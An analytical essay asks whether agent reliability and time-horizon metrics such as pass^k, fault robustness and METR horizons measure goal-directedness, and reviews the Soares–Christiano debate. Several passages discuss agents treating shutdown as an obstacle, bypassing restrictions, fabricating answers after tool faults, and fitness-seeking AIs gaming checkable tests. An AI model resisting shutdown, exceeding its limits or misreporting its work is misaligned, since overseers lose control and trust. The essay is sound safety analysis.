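# Do AI agent reliability and time-horizon metrics measure goal-directedness?

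## What the metrics measure and what goal-directedness means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads the state of its task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or uses up its budget. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and memory and runs the loop. Testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together, as the AI developer Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026).

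Developers and evaluators measure how long a task an agent can finish, how often it succeeds on repeated tries, and whether it recovers when something breaks. Philosophers and AI safety researchers often call a system goal-directed if it keeps reaching the same outcome despite disturbances. These descriptions sound alike, and if they refer to the same property, a company that makes its agents more reliable also makes them more goal-directed, whether or not it intends to. Safety researchers care about this because a system that works around every obstacle might also resist people's attempts to stop it.

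### One agent, one bug

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing software that makes discounted invoices a cent too high. A skilled programmer who had never seen the code would need about two hours. The agent reads the bug report and runs the test suite, but the test tool times out. It runs the suite again, and the failing tests point to a file of rounding rules. Somebody moved the file last week, so the path in the documentation is wrong. The agent searches the codebase, finds the file, corrects the rounding and reruns the tests, which pass.

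To estimate a time horizon, an evaluator would record only that this run succeeded on a two-hour task. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which evaluators predict that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The independent evaluator METR publishes a running series of these figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimating each by fitting a curve to an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster, and the figure does not measure how long it can work unattended. METR also wants a long task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next problem, counts as long. But the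 score does not reflect the timeout or the moved file, and the evaluator would have recorded the same success if the agent had met neither.

Now suppose the evaluator resets everything and gives the agent the same bug many more times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, proposed a metric for this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent tries at the same task. It falls quickly as k grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Another metric, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k tries, and it can be much higher than pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the model Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of 507 business-workflow tasks at least once in twenty tries, but its estimated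 chance of solving a task on all twenty was 17.60%.

Averages also don't show how successes are spread across tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single tries on the same benchmark. If it had that chance on every task, it would succeed twenty times in a row in only about one of every fifty thousand sets of twenty tries. Its actual pass^20 was 46.89%, so it solves nearly half the tasks almost every time and is unreliable or fails completely on the rest. METR found a similar pattern in a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. A high pass^k may therefore mean only that certain tasks are easy for a model, which is little evidence of what the agent would do if one of them went wrong.

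Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish this regularity from success. They define outcome consistency as the degree to which repeated tries at a task have the same result, whether success or failure. An agent that failed the billing bug task all twenty times would get a perfect consistency score on that task.

An evaluator can measure recovery only in runs where something goes wrong, and usually has to cause the fault deliberately. Fault robustness, another metric from Rabanser and colleagues, is the success rate with injected tool failures divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. If an agent normally fixes 80 bugs in 100 but only 60 when tools fail, it scores 0.75. The recovery rate is the share of errors or faults after which the agent still completes the task. In the billing run, it would be two out of two.

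Real recovery rates are much lower. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) covers 2,100 runs with injected faults, and the share ending in correct recovery ranged from 18.9% for the weakest model to 67.6% for the best. A recovery rate does not distinguish between runs that end in a wrong answer and runs that end in an honest report of failure. Between 6% and 26% of runs, depending on the model, ended with the agent confidently asserting a wrong answer. One agent received only half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the fault was a denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended with the agent honestly reporting failure.

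Papers also define recovery differently. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an agent as recovered if it completes the user's task after a hardware fault has corrupted the model's output, and reports recovery rates of 3.3% to 25.9% for malformed tool calls. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) counts an agent as recovered if it leaves its environment in the same final state as a separate run without faults. This measure is noisy, since two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time. Recovery rates from different papers are therefore not a sound basis for inferring a trend.

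### Convergence under perturbation

For comparison with these metrics, goal-directedness means convergence under perturbation, in which an agent changes its actions to reach the same target from different starting points and after disturbances.

- A target, meaning the outcome or set of outcomes toward which the behaviour tends. For the billing agent, it is correct invoices and a passing test suite.
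- A range of starting points. The bug report might be precise or vague, and the agent might begin in any folder of the codebase.
- A range of perturbations. A perturbation is a change to the agent's situation that would stop a fixed sequence of actions from reaching the outcome.
- Actions that change in response. The agent looks for the file elsewhere when it is not in the expected folder.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) ties purpose to negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining distance from the goal to adjust its next movement. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose, unlike a clock. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) describes "optimizing systems", which tend toward a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting states and keep doing so when disturbed. For example, if someone removes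 a wall from a half-built house, the builders put it back up.

Flint's class is deliberately wide. It includes trees and even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller group within it. The fourth part of the definition is meant to narrow the class. Philosophers have long struggled to find a rule that excludes such cases, and Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, uses a marble in a bowl to argue that no purely descriptive rule can. The difficulty is less pressing for software agents because, unlike a marble, they have a repertoire of actions to choose from. Each action is a separate command in a log, so an evaluator can check whether the agent's actions changed after the disturbance.

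A thermostat has all four parts in a simple form. Its target is a set temperature, it can start from a cold house or a warm one, and it switches the heating on when someone opens a window. But it senses only temperature and can only switch the heating on or off, so it can do nothing if the boiler runs out of fuel. By contrast, a fixed script that downloads last night's sales, totals them and emails the result may work a thousand nights in a row, with a perfect pass^k, yet have no capacity to steer toward that outcome. If someone renames one column in the sales file, the script stops or emails a wrong total.

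A person catching the 8:15 train is at the other end of the range. She leaves early if it snows, takes a taxi if the bus does not come, and runs if the taxi gets stuck. If the railway cancels the train and she buys a coach ticket instead, an onlooker also learns that her goal was to get to the meeting in the next city, not to catch the train. The onlooker could not have told those two goals apart while everything went smoothly.

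Goal-directedness in this sense comes in degrees. Flint grades a system by how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) also treats it as a continuum, and uses many trajectories to measure it in bacteria and in a human following a heat source. One good run proves very little, because a car that gets across town once need not be self-driving. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) uses this example to show that an observer has to vary the starting place and the traffic. Every such test also needs somebody to choose the target, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists.

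The two mishaps in the billing example sit at different points on this scale. A script with one extra line to retry the call would have survived the timeout, so the timeout is a perturbation only for a script without that line. The retry line would not have helped the script find the moved file. The step counts in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* show a similar difference. Compared with a clean run, agents took about half a step more after a timeout, but 1.47 more after a missing tool and 1.85 more after a renamed parameter, because they had to rebuild their plans. Persistence alone is a poor sign of correction, since an agent that calls the same tool with the same arguments is only repeating itself. In the same paper, between 12.5% and 22.2% of trials, depending on the kind of fault, included at least three consecutive calls to one tool after the fault, though some of those calls may have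 carried new arguments.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong claim is that reliability and time-horizon metrics measure goal-directedness, as a thermometer measures temperature. The weak claim is that rising scores are evidence of rising goal-directedness, as sales of winter coats are evidence of cold weather. Scores could also rise for other reasons, just as coat sales go up when coats are cheap.

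The strong claim is in some difficulty before any data comes in, because of what evaluators actually score.

| Metric | What differs between the runs | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The task and its length | Success or failure |
| pass^k | Chance variation between tries | Success on all k tries |
| Outcome consistency | Chance variation between tries | Agreement among tries, in success or in failure |
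| Fault robustness | The presence of injected tool failures | Success with faults relative to success without |
| Recovery rate | The error or fault that occurs | Completion of the task afterwards |

No entry in the right-hand column is a change of action. Four of the metrics score whether the agent reaches the target, and outcome consistency doesn't require the agent to reach it at all. A defender of the strong claim can reply that no agent reaches the target on a long enough task, in a messy enough setting, without correcting its course, so scoring success is enough. Nate Soares makes roughly this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). The reply is somewhat persuasive for fault robustness and recovery rate, where something has demonstrably gone wrong, but much less so for pass^k in an undisturbed environment.

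Which claim is true matters in practice. If the strong claim is true, a longer time horizon or a better recovery rate means a more goal-directed system, and a risk assessor can judge the degree from the developer's published scores. Developers also could not make an agent more reliable without making it more goal-directed. If the weak claim is true, a score might rise for other reasons, such as wider knowledge in the model or a scaffold that retries failed calls automatically. An assessor would then need a separate test for goal-directedness, and developers might be able to get some of the reliability they want without increasing it. Neither claim settles which goals an agent pursues. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intended.

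High scores without course correction would count against both claims. One clear case is enough to refute the strong claim as a general statement, and the sales script is such a case for pass^k. To refute the weak claim, evaluators would have to find this pattern across many models, with scores rising from one generation to the next while correction under perturbation stayed flat. That could happen if language-model agents do well by getting things right the first time. METR observes that agents often write code in one shot where a human would revise repeatedly. If first-time competence accounted for most of the growth in time horizons, the horizons could lengthen a great deal without any improvement in the ability to recover.

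Conversely, an agent can correct its course and still score low. It might retry the tests, find the moved file and attempt five different patches, all of which fail because it does not understand how the discount interacts with sales tax. It would get no credit for this on any metric except outcome consistency. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise cautions that an agent that fails consistently may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that task success does not isolate goal-directedness from capability. If such agents turned out to be common, the strong claim would fail for this reason too, and a low score would be weak evidence that an agent is not goal-directed.

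Under the definition of goal-directedness as convergence despite perturbation, the agent with the five bad patches does not converge on fixing the bug, because it never fixes it. It converges only on nearer outcomes, such as locating the file. This definition partly depends on ability, which favours the strong claim. If goal-directedness is closer to motivation, or to how fully a system uses the ability it has, the failed patches should count in the agent's favour, and the test needs to hold ability fixed.

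## The argument that succeeding at long tasks amounts to pursuing a goal

If agents could not finish long tasks without correcting their course, a time horizon would measure goal-directedness even though evaluators score only success. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued for roughly this in November 2023. Language models at the time could write a good paragraph but could not run a large engineering project. They also seemed to have little drive of their own, and some people were asking when the researchers who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares replied that the missing drive and the missing ability were more or less the same fact. His argument has four steps:

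1. A long task takes place in a large world that the agent sees only in part, so the agent will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed anyway, it has to get past each obstacle and then turn back toward the same target. If every obstacle sent it off toward something new, it would rarely arrive where it set out to go.
3. A system that keeps turning back toward one target, whatever gets in its way, "wants" that target in the behaviourist sense.
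4. An AI that gets better at long tasks will therefore also want things more. To imagine the ability without the wanting is to imagine a contradiction, or at least something extremely surprising.

By "behaviourist", Soares means that he is describing what a system does and makes no claim about its feelings or inner machinery. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program that wins however its opponent moves has some of it, though only on a chessboard. The idea is very close to convergence under perturbation.

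### How much is true by definition

The argument defines wanting as turning back toward an outcome after a perturbation, so no experiment could refute the step from one to the other. The claim that success requires turning back is almost as secure. A perturbation by definition defeats a fixed sequence of actions, so an agent that meets one and still reaches the outcome, without luck or outside help, must have changed its actions. How often long tasks contain perturbations remains an open question, and answering it requires examining the tasks.

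How strongly a long time horizon suggests that an agent corrects its course depends on how often tasks present obstacles that would defeat a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose each hour of a task has an independent 10% chance of such an obstacle. An agent that never corrects its course can finish an n-hour task only if no obstacle occurs, so its chance of success is at most 0.9^n, which is 81% for two hours and 12% for twenty. Its 50% time horizon is therefore at most about six and a half hours, and any agent with a longer horizon must correct its course at least some of the time. But if the chance is 1% an hour, an agent could have a horizon of 69 hours without ever correcting its course.

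The chance also varies between agents, because many obstacles are the agent's own mistakes. A better programmer introduces fewer bugs and so has fewer to fix. A developer can therefore lengthen an agent's horizon by making it less error-prone or better at recovering, but only better recovery makes it more goal-directed.

Soares thinks that even a very good plan can't replace correction along the way, and he explained why in an earlier comment that a reader brought into the discussion. Suppose a biologist's next experiment always depends on the result of the last. A plan for the whole project would need a branch for every possible result. With three possible results at each of twenty stages, that makes about 3.5 billion branches (3^20), and for the more surprising ones the planner would have to invent new theories to explain results that will never occur. It is far easier to send something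 that can think about the actual results as they arrive. Even in chess, nobody can write down all their moves at the start of a game.

This is a strong argument about scientific research, and probably about running a company. It is weaker for a benchmark task, where the files stay where the evaluators put them and the most common surprise may be the agent's own error. It also doesn't show that an agent needs much flexibility to deal with the surprises it does meet. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine made of an enormous number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". Such a machine might tidy a house reliably for years. It would correct its course whenever its rules covered the problem, but it would not look for new ways to tidy the house, and there is no reason to expect it to succeed in a house unlike the one it was designed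 for.

Language models may do some of their correcting this way. Their training data contain many examples of timeouts and moved files, along with programmers' responses to them, and an agent that searches for a missing file may be repeating a very common response. Such an agent still reaches its target when the problems are familiar, so a long time horizon on familiar kinds of work is poor evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar kinds.

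Soares calls his point almost tautological, which makes it hard to attack but uninformative about any particular agent. If "wanting" just means overcoming the obstacles in long tasks, then an agent that overcomes them wants something by definition, but a risk assessor still does not know what other obstacles it would overcome. The argument is useful if it is read as a prediction that agents with long horizons will also cope with kinds of disturbance that nobody has tested. That prediction could be false. An agent might handle every software fault an evaluator can devise but give up when a colleague is unhelpful.

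### A target, but perhaps not the intended one

This argument doesn't establish what the target is, and Soares makes a separate claim about that, for which he admits to giving even less argument. The target an AI pursues, he says, need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one its user asked for. He considers an exact match very unlikely and expects a complicated mix of things that happened to coincide with the intended target during training. His example is human evolution. Early humans who sought good food, warm nights and admiring friends also left many descendants, so an alien observer might have concluded that they were trying to maximise their genetic fitness, but their descendants went on to invent birth control.

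Tests with perturbations can show that an agent's behaviour converges, but they can't distinguish between two targets that coincide in every tested situation. Before the train was cancelled, the traveller would have acted the same way whether her goal was to catch it or to get to her meeting. Similarly, the billing agent may be aiming at correct invoices or only at passing a test suite. If the evaluator uses that test suite to score the run, an agent with either aim gets full marks. Time horizons and pass^k can therefore measure, at best, how well an agent converges on whatever the scorer checks.

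Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, suggested in the comments that the most probable unintended target is reward, or something that always accompanied reward or helped to get it. He thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of training situations is likely to want one of these, and that this tendency grows with general competence and has no special connection with long tasks. He regards his version as much closer to a tautology than Soares's, and adds that developers get evidence about it every time they train a model.

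*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, develops a similar idea. Fitness-seekers are AIs that try to do well only in ways that people can easily verify. Redwood compares their output to a Potemkin village, with good façades and little behind them. Such an agent might be excellent at work that an automatic test can check and careless at work that only an expert could judge. It would have a long time horizon on most benchmarks, since benchmarks need tasks that are easy to score. Users would discover its carelessness in the areas nobody had measured. Redwood also warns that such motives may be unstable, and that an AI could acquire more ambitious ones during a large project.

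Soares infers from his two claims that people may be unable to stop such a system. Suppose its developers give it harder and harder problems, and it grows more capable as it works on them. Eventually they realise that it is not pursuing what they trained it for or what they asked for. By then it is very good at noticing obstacles and finding ways past them, and their attempt to shut it down is another obstacle for it to get past.

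The definition of wanting does not support this last step, because an agent converges only over some range of perturbations. A thermostat corrects for an open window but does nothing to protect its power cable. To resist shutdown, an agent would have to recognise that somebody was about to stop it, have some action available that would help, and treat that person's intervention as an obstacle to work around, as it would a broken tool. Agents have already bypassed restrictions to finish their tasks, so they can treat at least some deliberate barriers this way, but how far this extends is an empirical question.

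An agent has a reason to resist shutdown only if shutdown also conflicts with its target. If the billing agent's target is to correct the invoices unless the user says stop, it has no reason to work around a stop command. The target does not have to be strange or secret to create a conflict. An agent that aimed only at correct invoices, exactly as the user had asked, would have a reason to carry on after she changed her mind. To find out whether an agent will accept shutdown, an assessor therefore has to find out whether deference to people is part of its target, and a time horizon of two hours or two weeks is almost no evidence of that.

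### The model, the agent and the prompt

Christiano's main objection was that Soares had overstated the link between long tasks and wanting. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he described a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" Someone could ask it again after every setback, carry out each answer, and so bring about X over several months. To test whether the system itself wants X, Christiano proposed asking it about Y instead. If its advice about Y is just as good, it may simply be skilled at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

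Christiano was equally unimpressed by one of Soares's examples of a long task, writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. An author can decide what will happen, write it down, and then add hints of it to the earlier chapters. Christiano saw no reason a model without desires would find this hard. He also thought the evidence had begun to count against Soares, because AI systems were managing longer and longer tasks without showing the kind of wanting that worries people. In his view, a theory linking the two should lose credibility as this continues.

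Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that a language model with the right training and prompt, running in a scaffold, does want things. He placed such systems somewhere along a spectrum and expected future ones to be further along. On this view, an agent wants what its prompt tells it to want. He treated whether people can see and control those wants as a separate question, and objected to defining "want" in a way that settles it. He pointed out that the essay's title states a correlation between ability and wanting, with no mention of hidden or uncontrollable wanting.

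Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave two reasons to think that the wants of 2023's agents were harmless. People designed the prompts and scaffolds that gave the agents their goals, and they could read an agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. He compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's work but whose manager cares about the long run, so the company can carry out a five-year plan that the employee has no interest in. Greenblatt thought this was at least a plausible way to complete long tasks without the kind of wanting that arguments about risk depend on.

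Much of this dispute disappears once the participants say which system they mean. The model inside the billing agent can answer questions about invoices and sailing equally well. The whole agent also includes the action loop and the instruction to fix the bug, and it keeps returning to the bug until the tests pass. The agent is therefore goal-directed, and its goal is set by an instruction that the user can rewrite. Evaluators measure the time horizons of agents, not of models alone, so Christiano's question-answering system is not a counterexample to the strong claim. If a loop were added that kept asking that system about X and acting on the answers, the combined system would converge on X.

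Christiano's objection does damage the step from goal-directedness to danger. He said the argument slides between two meanings of "want". In the broad sense, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it. Arguments about risk depend on a narrower sense, in which people cannot choose what the system wants and cannot reliably test for it. If Soares means the broad sense, then language-model agents already wanted things in 2023, and it is odd of him to describe them as lacking desire. If he means the narrow one, being able to complete long tasks does not imply wanting. Christiano said he would rather show people examples of agents achieving goals and point out how alarming it would be if more competent ones worked at cross-purposes to humans. Kokotajlo answered that this was almost exactly the pitch he already gave.

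One commenter predicted that AIs would manage long tasks without any general goal that they carried from one situation to another. He expected most of their agency to come from scaffolds that told the model to plan, criticise its plan, carry it out and review the results. He tried to settle the question with a dated forecast, giving a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs would be able to write novels that blinded human raters, or language models that mostly agreed with them, judged better than a randomly chosen bookshop novel at least half the time. If that happened, he was 85% confident that AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do it.

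The deadline passed in December 2025, and the part about tools is still hard to score. Another commenter had objected that nobody knew how to define "tool-like", and that the disagreement was almost entirely about that definition. The forecaster offered to let a panel of AI researchers rate how much a system seemed to want things, but the two sides never agreed on terms.

His broader prediction looks half right. Agents now complete software projects that would take a programmer a full working day, and they mostly do so without a standing goal. An agent that spends Monday on a billing bug will spend Tuesday on a tax form if its user asks, so in that respect it remains a tool. But it works very differently from the GPT-4 of 2023, which usually answered a question and stopped. A current agent may take hundreds of actions and change its approach many times before it reports back.

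The forecaster was also wrong to expect that scaffolds would supply most of the agency. Developers have since trained models heavily on long tasks with tools, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Much of an agent's persistence now comes from the model itself, and a simple scaffold is often enough. Greenblatt said in 2023 that his reassurance would lapse if most of an agent's power came to depend on such training. That reassurance no longer holds, so an assessor cannot rule out hidden goals by reading the prompt, though this does not prove that today's models have them.

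### One observation, two reactions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the essay for a vote on the best posts of 2023. He presents its main insight as a duality between two reactions to the fact that language models do not seem to try hard, on their own, to accomplish long-term goals. People who worry about AI are relieved, while people who want an AI that can found and run a company are disappointed and try to fix the problem. Byrnes argues that to the extent that they succeed, they remove the reason for relief.

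The duality is a useful corrective for anyone who treats an agent's shortcomings as a safety feature, but it is exact only if investors and safety researchers have the same shortcoming in mind. An investor complains that the agent gives up halfway through a two-week project. That may reassure a safety researcher too, but the researcher may be more reassured that the agent has no projects of its own and drops a task when told to. A developer can fix the investor's complaint without changing either of those traits.

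Byrnes nonetheless voted strongly against including the essay among the year's best. He thought it said obvious things in a meandering way and ignored the real reasons for hope, of which he lists three that could work at least in principle:

- An AI can want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, as people do. If the wish to act well is strong enough, it will win when the two conflict.
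- Developers might build the want in such a way that betraying people never looks attractive to the AI, even in situations unlike its training. Byrnes thinks the idea is sound but doubts that the methods people have proposed for it are practical.
- People can decide not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals by themselves, and keep humans in the loop despite the economic pressure to remove them.

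Rising time horizons are some evidence against relying on developers' restraint, because they show developers building increasingly autonomous systems. They don't bear on the other possibilities. An agent with strong scruples and an agent with none would get the same excellent scores, unless the test included a task that couldn't be finished without doing something wrong.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a way developers might try to make an AI want something safer. Suppose an AI has six months to reach some objective. A person reviews each hour of its work and rates how good its actions look for the long-term aim, and the AI is rewarded for these ratings rather than for the final result. The AI may then come to want the reviewer's approval for the next hour and care little about what happens in month six. It might also perform worse, since the best action will sometimes look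 bad to the reviewer. Nobody in the discussion could say how much performance a developer would lose this way. The size of the loss matters because a company whose rivals train on final results will be reluctant to accept a large one.

### What customers pay for

The same pressure underlies a common argument that AI companies will build goal-directed systems whatever their intentions. People want AI to get things done, and they will pay more for a system that does so reliably. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, make this argument with a purely behavioural definition, on which a system is goal-directed if it ensures fairly reliably that some objective comes about.

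With that definition, the commercial argument is hard to resist, and the strong claim becomes nearly trivial because pass^k measures reliability directly. But the definition doesn't require the system to correct its course. The script that emails the sales total every night would count as goal-directed, even though nobody worries that it will resist being switched off. Customers will pay for reliability, but whether that means paying for convergence under perturbation depends on how much disturbance the system will face in their work.

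Jenner and Treutlein reply, in effect, that customers will keep asking for harder things. They accept that an AI could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But they argue that any system that reliably achieves something all of humanity has so far failed to achieve must find strategies nobody has thought of, and that many of these involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition can also make an ordinary objective harder. An AI that places advertisements well enough to win an election may be safe, but once both parties have one, each needs an AI that can beat the other's.

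Grace, whose essay they were answering, doubts that the market pushes that far. She describes a range of goal-directedness that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system so devoted to keeping a room at 68 degrees that it influences the culture and builds a mining empire to pay for better insulation. Customers benefit from some movement along this range, since they don't have to plan for a system that can work out its own strategy. But they also suffer from the side effects of a system that pursues a slightly wrong objective too hard. Grace therefore expects the most profitable level to be well short of the maximum. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, from Grace's research group, AI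 Impacts, gives the example of horses, which have some goals of their own and are probably worth far more to their owners than horses that zealously optimised for something would be.

This reply works well for harms that fall on the customer, but Grace concedes that some will fall on other people, so the market will probably supply more goal-directedness than is good for society. The reply is also weaker for harms that nobody notices in time. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people will not knowingly build systems that lead to disaster, but they think that things could go wrong too gradually for anyone to see, or that safety methods could work up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail.

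A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's response argued that reliability in the commercial sense already includes control. Modern cars are much more powerful than early ones and also safer, because brakes and steering improved faster than engines did. Someone buying an AI agent also wants power she can direct. If she cancels an order and the agent buys the goods anyway, she will call it unreliable, even if it overcame many obstacles to do so.

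The comparison is fair up to a point, and it exposes a gap between what customers mean by reliability and what evaluators measure. The usual metrics give an agent no credit for stopping when told to or for switching to a new objective halfway through. If a user interrupted one run in ten and the agent obeyed each time, a scorer that checked only whether the task was finished would count those runs as failures. A developer who optimised for that score would have a small incentive to make the agent carry on. Customers would push the other way if they noticed this happening. Cars improved partly because crashes are obvious, but customers may keep using an agent that exceeds its instructions unnoticed and delivers what looks like good work.

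## Time-horizon data and whether agents recover from setbacks

METR's time-horizon estimates have risen from under four minutes, for the GPT-4 of early 2023, to about a working week in November 2026. If long tasks force agents to correct their course, this growth should partly reflect better recovery from setbacks. But horizons also lengthen when agents make fewer mistakes, so the growth alone doesn't show how much recovery has improved.

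### From human times to a 50% point

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the test that METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take more than eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR then works as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, with the same instructions as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a two-hour task.
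2. METR puts the model in a scaffold, tunes the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and gives the agent six independent runs at every task in the main set.
3. Reviewers look for runs that cheated and correct their scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where α reflects how able the agent is and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer.
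5. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, an agent with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7 has a horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is about 80% on a 32-minute task and 20% on a task of eight and a half hours.

The human times are less reliable than this arithmetic makes them look. METR had usable measurements for most of the short tasks but for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. The people it timed were also new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project.

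METR's method fits a logistic curve that has no theory behind it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and describes the logistic form as a convenience, not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. A simple exponential decay curve ranked the models in much the same order. A good logistic fit therefore doesn't show what agents do when something goes wrong.

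### A faster trend on longer tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the time-horizon metric. In its data, the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising the task suite in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023.

Some of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts this in exchange for a better suite.

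Agents then became too capable for the task suite to measure their time horizons precisely. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had too few tasks that the agent could fail. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

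On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had given only a 20% chance that horizons would exceed roughly 40 hours by the end of the year.

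The update's results were weaker on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, adds that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Despite this improvement, METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

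The contrast matters for goal-directedness because a system that corrects its course needs some way to tell how far off it is. An agent fixing a bug can run the tests after every change, but an agent designing an evaluation has no such signal and may not notice that it has gone wrong. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same divide inside AI companies. Agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but they do much worse when they need strategic judgment or have to anticipate an adversary. Training probably explains much of this, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Whatever the cause, the horizons come mostly from tasks in which an agent can easily discover its mistakes, so any skill at correction they reflect may not carry over to tasks where it can't.

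Horizons are also shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasters' extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks from their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a criticism of the extrapolations more than of METR, which has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. The gap could come from vaguer instructions, missing context or more setbacks during the task. Naam's comparison doesn't separate these causes, and only the last has much to do with recovery.

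### What an extra hour of horizon is worth

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, so readers may treat all doublings as equal gains. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian checked whether doublings are equal gains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using METR's results for 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared these estimates with how long the tasks take humans.

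Longer tasks are more difficult for AI over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rises between about two minutes and thirty minutes. A modest improvement can therefore take a model's horizon from three minutes to thirty, while the same tenfold increase from thirty minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that curves that allow for this predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, on all twelve measures they tried. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

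Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that makes no reference to time. After rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's published horizons, and are closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons are. METR's chart may therefore reflect general ability at software tasks, which happens to correspond to human completion time over most of the range. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this correspondence may not hold for longer tasks.

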